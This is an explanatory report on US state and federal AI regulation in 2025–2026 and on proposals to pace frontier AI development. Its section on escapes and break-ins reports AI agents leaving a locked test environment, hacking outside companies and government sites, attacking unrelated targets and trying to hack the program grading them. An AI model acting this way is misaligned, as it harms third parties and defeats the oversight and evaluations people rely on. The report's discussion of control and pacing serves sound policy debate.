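Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and much of the regulation has come from states. They enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai reported by S&P Global. Most deal with particular uses, such as faked election videos or software that screens job applicants, but a few apply to frontier developers.

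California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important of these. It uses Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

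Any frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises not to release a model whose hacking ability passes a certain level, and then releases it anyway, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But each company decides what to promise, and a vague framework is hard to violate. A $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

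New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed its own law on the largest developers, and Massachusetts legislators are negotiating a bill that could require independent evaluations, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

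### The moratorium

The first attempt to override state AI laws was in Congress. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws to Trump's budget bill. Senate Republicans tied the ban to broadband money, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version before turning against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Members of both parties and Republican governors had objected that it would weaken protections for children and violate states' rights.

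The vote count exaggerates the opposition because, once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain from losing in public. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the provision, voted to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republican leaders were circulating new language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed.

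### The executive order of December 2025

Trump acted alone on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, because only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that rest on them override state law. So the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works indirectly:

- The attorney general creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
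- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on the list lose access to certain federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. A state that already has such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while it receives the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
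- The FTC explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The order also asked for draft legislation, which was to exempt state laws on child safety and on a state's own use of AI, as well as most state laws on data centres.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The other measures moved more slowly. The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March, and the broadband penalty and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline both depend on it.

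The broadband money gives the federal government a lot of leverage over states, which are waiting for about $20 billion left over from a $42.45 billion programme to extend internet access. At the end of June, Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, told a House subcommittee that guidance on the money would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September her agency said that more guidance was not coming soon, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026).

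The condition on broadband funds may also be illegal. Lawfare points out that the order bases it on the broadband law's provisions about approving plans and using funds. Congress wrote that law in 2021 to connect homes to the internet, and courts generally expect Congress to state conditions on state funding clearly. Even so, a governor who needs the money may hesitate to sign an AI bill while the condition's legality is unsettled.

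### What happened in the courts

The task force's first target was Colorado, the only state whose law Trump had criticised in the order. In 2024 Colorado had passed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Musk's xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. The department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to take race and sex into account, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an assistant attorney general accusing the state of forcing "woke DEI ideology" into products.

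Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. From January 2027 companies must tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, and developers must give business customers information on known risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The administration got much of what it wanted, but it was not solely responsible, because Colorado's legislators had already delayed the law under pressure from industry.

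The FTC's theory also centres on Colorado. Suppose a state's discrimination law leads a developer to adjust a model that scores loan applicants. In the administration's view, the original scores were truthful and the adjusted ones mislead people, so the state law must give way to the federal ban on deception. The commission released a draft policy statement along these lines for comment on 1 July, nearly four months late. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the draft names the Colorado law, which the state had by then repealed. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. A policy statement does not bind judges in any case, and the theory needs much more argument to show that adjusted scores are deceptive.

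Minnesota has had more success so far in defending its law, which bans AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from clothed photographs and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds in late July, days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling left the free speech question largely open, and xAI has appealed.

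In a case more relevant to SB 53, xAI is challenging a separate California law that makes developers disclose what data they trained on. A district court refused to block the law, and California has asked the federal appeals court to agree, arguing that the state has an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. SB 53 also requires companies to disclose information, and Trump's order told the Commerce Department to look for state disclosure rules that violate free speech. A win for xAI would give SB 53's opponents a useful precedent.

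By the end of November 2026, the task force had not persuaded any court to strike down a state AI law. States were regulating AI more six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

### Congress tries again

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had ordered, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

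In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have overridden California's training-data law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

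Their FRONTIER Act, from July, is narrower. It would create federal duties on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and stop states from adding their own in those areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

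In November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state that allowed 30 days could not keep its own. Under the July version, New York would also lose its rule.

### One rule or many?

In his order, Trump argues for a single standard, saying that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders.

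The cost argument is strongest for small companies. If complying with each state's rules cost $300,000 a year in lawyers and paperwork, complying in ten states would take 30% of the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales, but only 0.6% for one with $500 million. Start-ups are mostly exempt from the main duties in SB 53, which begin at $500 million in revenue. Laws like Colorado's, which apply far beyond the biggest developers, are a greater concern for them. California's law also lets the state accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports, which would reduce duplicate reporting.

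The argument that a state's AI law affects people outside its borders is stronger in practice than in law. Developers sell much the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. A letter associated with Republican representatives Evans and Langworthy objects that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator", and people in Texas have no vote in New York. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and rejected the idea that large effects elsewhere are enough to void a law.

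Congress can address the complaint about New York at any time by passing a national law. But Trump's order tells officials to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists", and a successful lawsuit in that period would remove a state law without replacing it. If a court struck down SB 53 now, no American law would require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework until New York's took effect. Ordinary law on fraud and negligence would still apply, but mostly after somebody had suffered harm. A single national standard is a reasonable goal, which the FRONTIER Act attempts to meet, but removing state rules before one is in place is much harder to defend.

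The state laws replace only part of what Trump revoked. They require companies to tell the public more than Biden required, but as of December 2026 no law requires a developer to tell the federal government that it is starting a very large training run. Anyone who wanted to slow frontier training by law would need that information first. The table compares the main duties, with state entries from California, New York and Colorado.

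| Duty on a frontier developer | December 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs and the protection of weights to the federal government | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Give the federal government safety test results | Yes | Only if the company volunteers for review |
| Report very large computing clusters to the federal government | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | California: yes, for large developers. New York: from 1 January 2027 |
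| Publish a report with each new frontier model | No | California: yes |
| Report serious safety incidents | No | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York: within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| Send a government summaries of risks from internal use | No | California: yes, for large developers |
| Protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks | General employment law only | California: yes |
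| Disclose training data | California law passed, not yet in force | California: yes |
| Tell business customers about known risks | Colorado law passed, not yet in force | Colorado: from 1 January 2027, under the narrower law |

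## Who wants AI development to slow, and how?

During 2026, companies, employees and researchers made proposals that would delay some AI models or at least make a delay possible. If the government reinstated the requirement that companies report large training runs, it would learn more about what they were building, but this would not delay any model.

### Two earlier calls

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. If the labs refused, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who launched xAI that July, but no leading company stopped.

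In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

### The employees' letter

AI industry staff addressed slowing AI development in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures early on and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, although Meta's Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown.

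The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

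Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so it does not ask anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the labs to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

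Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other, but each would most like to race while the other slows down, and least like to slow down while the other races. Each company is then better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. An agreement with penalties can change the outcome. However, a company that thinks the risks are small does not prefer a joint slowdown to a race, so an agreement would have to bind it against its wishes.

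### The escapes and break-ins

A week before the letter came out, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They had hacked into at least two companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios reports that they did this to score higher on a test of cybersecurity skills. OpenAI paused its training, and Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

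METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the findings of its investigation on 26 August. In his September essay, Amodei links to the investigation and describes a swarm of agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, and they tried to hack the program that graded them. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

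Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

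In late September, OpenAI said agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for a Department of Education data service, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents do not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. The evaluation group Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Hours after disclosing its agents' behavior, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months.

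These incidents are good evidence that leading developers cannot yet reliably contain their agents or keep them to the task. They are weaker evidence about what the agents would do outside a test, because human error contributed to the Anthropic cases and testers who ask a model to hack things make a break-in more likely.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For that to happen, the agents' abilities would have to keep growing quickly while their behaviour stayed as bad and defenders failed to keep up. The summer's events support his concern about behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about whether defenders will keep up, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair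 weaknesses.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to build its successors. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR report on the subject in the autumn led many people to reconsider how soon they expected very powerful AI. They included the members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario "AI 2027". The group's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors considered it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

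When AI speeds up only some research tasks, research as a whole speeds up by less. Suppose writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because experiments would still take as long to run and people would still have to decide what to try. The speedup becomes much larger once AI can also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

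There is therefore good reason to think AI already speeds up AI research. Any claim about whether this will become a runaway process is a forecast, and the July signatories themselves say the size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

### Amodei's September plan

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved that AI was now a tool of national strategic importance, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far off. By September he had concluded that safety work could not keep up unless capabilities grew more slowly.

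Amodei also writes that a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023 because it was unclear what anybody would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so he compares studying their alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he writes, do misbehave in interesting ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

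This is a reasonable case for slowing down now, since researchers can learn more from a real escape than an imagined one. It is less convincing as a case against the 2023 letter, because governments could have used those three years to train inspectors and write rules without needing misbehaving models.

His plan has three steps. He does not insist on taking them in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
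2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China, where checking compliance would be hardest.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Embedded evaluators matter because much of what worries Amodei happens before a model is released, while a company is training it or using it internally. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but cannot order the company to keep it.

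Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among leading firms to hold back products would normally hurt customers. Shared safety tests carry less legal risk than an agreement on release dates, so the companies could start with the tests while Congress considers the rest.

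### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked for legislation. In it, Amodei repeats that stopping or pausing AI would be neither feasible nor desirable and sets out five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes and assesses the main ones for the AI Futures Project:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
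- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
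- **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a commercial release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public were unacceptable. It would follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This answers much of Karpf's complaint, because evaluators would be backed by an authority that could block models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also wants states to stay free to go further in most areas, and would not let a company escape liability for harm just because it had complied with the law. Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture.

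An agency would still have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects these judgements to be disputed, because little is known about how to assess the risks, but would rather the government make them than the companies. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power a company may use for AI research. An inspector can count operations without deciding how dangerous a model is. But the same chips can serve customers or run experiments, so the inspector would have to know what each cluster was doing. A cap would also hold back a lot of harmless research.

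### How much time would the wait buy?

The waiting period, the most concrete part of Amodei's proposal, would stop a developer from using a new model to build better ones. Researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime, and the developer could still offer the new one to customers.

Suppose the new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the old one. During a 60-day wait, they do work that would take 40 days with the new model, so they lose 20 days. If the new model makes them three times as fast, the same work would take 20 days, so they lose 40. The rule therefore delays research more when models are improving quickly, which fits Amodei's description of it as a control rod for the process of AI building AI. In this simple example, though, the loss is always less than 60 days per model.

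Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. Lifland similarly estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

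Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the numbers are. They may also be too high, because he generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

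Even so, four months is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. To provide that much time, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably or stop some models altogether.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give their wish to keep people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They set out two principles:

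- The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
- A developer that wants to pass each capability threshold has to show that it has sufficient safeguards.

Amodei's waiting period limits speed, so a company that waited long enough could in principle build anything. Altman and Brockman would also limit how advanced AI becomes. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

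To measure the level, they propose perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended eight days earlier as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's internal scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows it a passage and records the probability it gives to each word (strictly, each fragment) that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

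perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving that probability to one in eight lowers the perplexity to 8. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that later techniques mainly make use of it.

Perplexity would be useful as a single number that every company can compute, provided they all use the same text and account for differences in how models split it into fragments. But it does not directly measure hacking or deception. Later trial-and-error training, better tools or a larger team of agents can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions, and a limit based on perplexity alone would miss these gains.

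Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the memo does not specify the first limit or who would check compliance or punish violations. It only ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since the principles would matter a good deal once somebody put numbers to them, but so far they cannot stop any training run.

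Other leading figures have given less detail. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Musk backed the direction of Amodei's September plan. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen, who report all three positions, also note that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

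### Those who want a stop

The AI Futures Project supports several of Amodei's principles but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland thinks a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race.

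Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as expecting a slowdown within the United States to be nearly enough. Lifland thinks learning to align a superintelligent system with high confidence would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Nobody can reliably measure how close the research is to succeeding, so anyone unsure has to decide which mistake would be worse.

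Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, also called for a pause in November. He wants it to last until alignment and security are much better, and he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. In Congress, Sanders and Casar want a pause too.

VandeHei and Allen write that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff now think it unsafe to release the companies' strongest internal models, and that some would stop training new ones altogether. Their view is worth taking seriously because they may have seen models that outsiders have not. But VandeHei and Allen do not say how many employees hold this view or what test results it is based on.

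In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that a pause could backfire if developers later had to resume from a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because a government could speed development up or slow it down as circumstances changed. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits it might not bring. The AI Futures Project had offered a definition in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a long enough delay would look much like a pause.

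### What the companies have done alone

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has pushed back its release schedule for frontier models. As an experiment, it has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. It has delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

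Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue during the delay. He thinks this figure is slightly too low.

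OpenAI's pauses in July and September followed specific failures. Condon reports that in September OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause did real harm to OpenAI's competitive position.

Critics say that Anthropic is still racing. Mowshowitz argues that it is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this encourages its competitors to run both races. Karpf observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, which has since gone ahead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first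 thought that Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but changed this to 85 after the 14-day promise. Häggström wants the car to stop.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that being ahead lets it get other companies to follow its example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

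Anthropic accepts a 14-day delay alone, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everybody, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict. The company may be able to accept a longer delay alone. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, so investors do not seem to have expected the delays to cost it much.

The table sets out the main proposals, followed by the steps that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken on their own.

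| Who asks or acts | What would slow | Who enforces | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The labs, or governments if they refuse | At least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated, but a ban would need governments | Until there is scientific consensus and strong public support |
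| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; automated AI research if it becomes necessary | An international effort with US support would develop the means | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Growth of frontier capabilities | Embedded evaluators check; companies and governments coordinate | Not fixed; an extra year or two would help greatly |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of new models to build better ones; models with unacceptable risks | Government, under a new law | 60 to 90 days per model at first; blocked models until they are safe enough |
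| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Models that would pass a capability threshold | Not stated | Until the developer shows sufficient safeguards |
| AI Futures Project | All AI research and development, then its pace under an international deal | Governments | Probably many years |
| Christiano | AI development | Not stated | Until alignment and security are much better |
| Some OpenAI and Anthropic staff | Training of new frontier models | Not stated | Not stated |
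| Anthropic, alone | Its use of new models in capabilities research; pretraining of its next model | Itself | 14 days per model; at least six weeks |
| OpenAI, alone | Training of its latest models, in July and September 2026 | Itself | In September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |

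## Why do officials leave safety to the companies?

Trump and Sacks have argued for leaving AI safety to the companies mostly in social media posts and remarks to reporters, with some help from Huang and conservative columnists. The administration has not published a full case, and the arguments are not always consistent. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Garekar reports, while Sacks thinks the leaders want regulation because it would protect them from competitors.

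### "The whole thing is a hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump told Huang on speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). He suggested that the pushback helped "political people" or perhaps China (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). He had been less absolute a day earlier, when he allowed for guardrails but complained of "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc).

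Huang dismissed predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science". But he praised Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over AI's dangers, and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. The week before, he had suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity helps the security industry sell its products.

This view has some merit. Engineers can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, but nobody has a tested theory of when an AI system would escape human control. Some earlier warnings now look excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. The 2023 open letter asked companies not to train models more powerful than GPT-4, and they have since trained many without causing a catastrophe.

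Still, a hoax requires people who know their warnings are false, and Trump has offered no evidence that they do. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson, comes closest to providing any. It reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's message were linked to groups with funding from an Anthropic investor's philanthropy. (Erickson says Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.) Those links may help explain why the message spread so quickly, but they have no bearing on whether it is true.

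The July escape of OpenAI's agents is harder to dismiss, and Amodei treats it as a warning of what a more capable swarm could do. On 30 November Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers, who have no AI model to sell, were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

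Trump and Huang have good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that AI will destroy humanity. But a realistic chance of serious harm is enough to justify precautions, and the evidence doesn't support a prediction nearly as confident as "won't happen." Huang also has money at stake. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the day of the call, when investors feared a slowdown in spending.

### "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission"

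Scribner reports that Huang advised any AI company that feels it has lost control to pause or slow its own work. Sacks had made a similar argument on 13 September. He backed any company frightened enough to slow down, but told it to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Later events partly supported his view. OpenAI paused training again that month without being ordered to, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delays. A company knows its own models better than any official. It can stop a training run the day it finds a problem and resume once it has fixed it.

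The difficulty is that competing labs face a prisoner's dilemma. In a two-lab example, invented scores represent everything a lab cares about, including profit and safety. Each lab gets 2 if both race and 3 if both slow down. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

If the second lab slows down, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the second lab races, the first gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for the second lab. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Sacks is right that neither lab needs permission to slow down, but each would be worse off doing it alone.

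A lab that pauses can fall behind quickly. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a METR finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a lab stopped for eight months, its rivals' models could handle tasks four times as long as when it stopped. Felstead also quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

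Real labs have more options than the two in the example. They face the same choice repeatedly and can watch each other, so one can slow down a little and see whether others follow. Anthropic's 14-day wait is one such test. This works best when each lab expects to compete for many more years. A lab that thinks it is months away from automating its own research has much less reason to worry about how competitors will treat it later.

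### What competitors may agree

The two labs could reach the better result by agreeing to slow down, but the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. These include deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and a joint pause appears to be a deal to limit output.

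Felstead compares versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because the labs have not agreed on anything.
- Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Lawyers could defend this more easily than a direct deal, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.
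- The labs promise each other to pause. This carries the most risk.

Labs are more likely to keep a promise if they put it in writing, check on each other and punish cheating. But those steps would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

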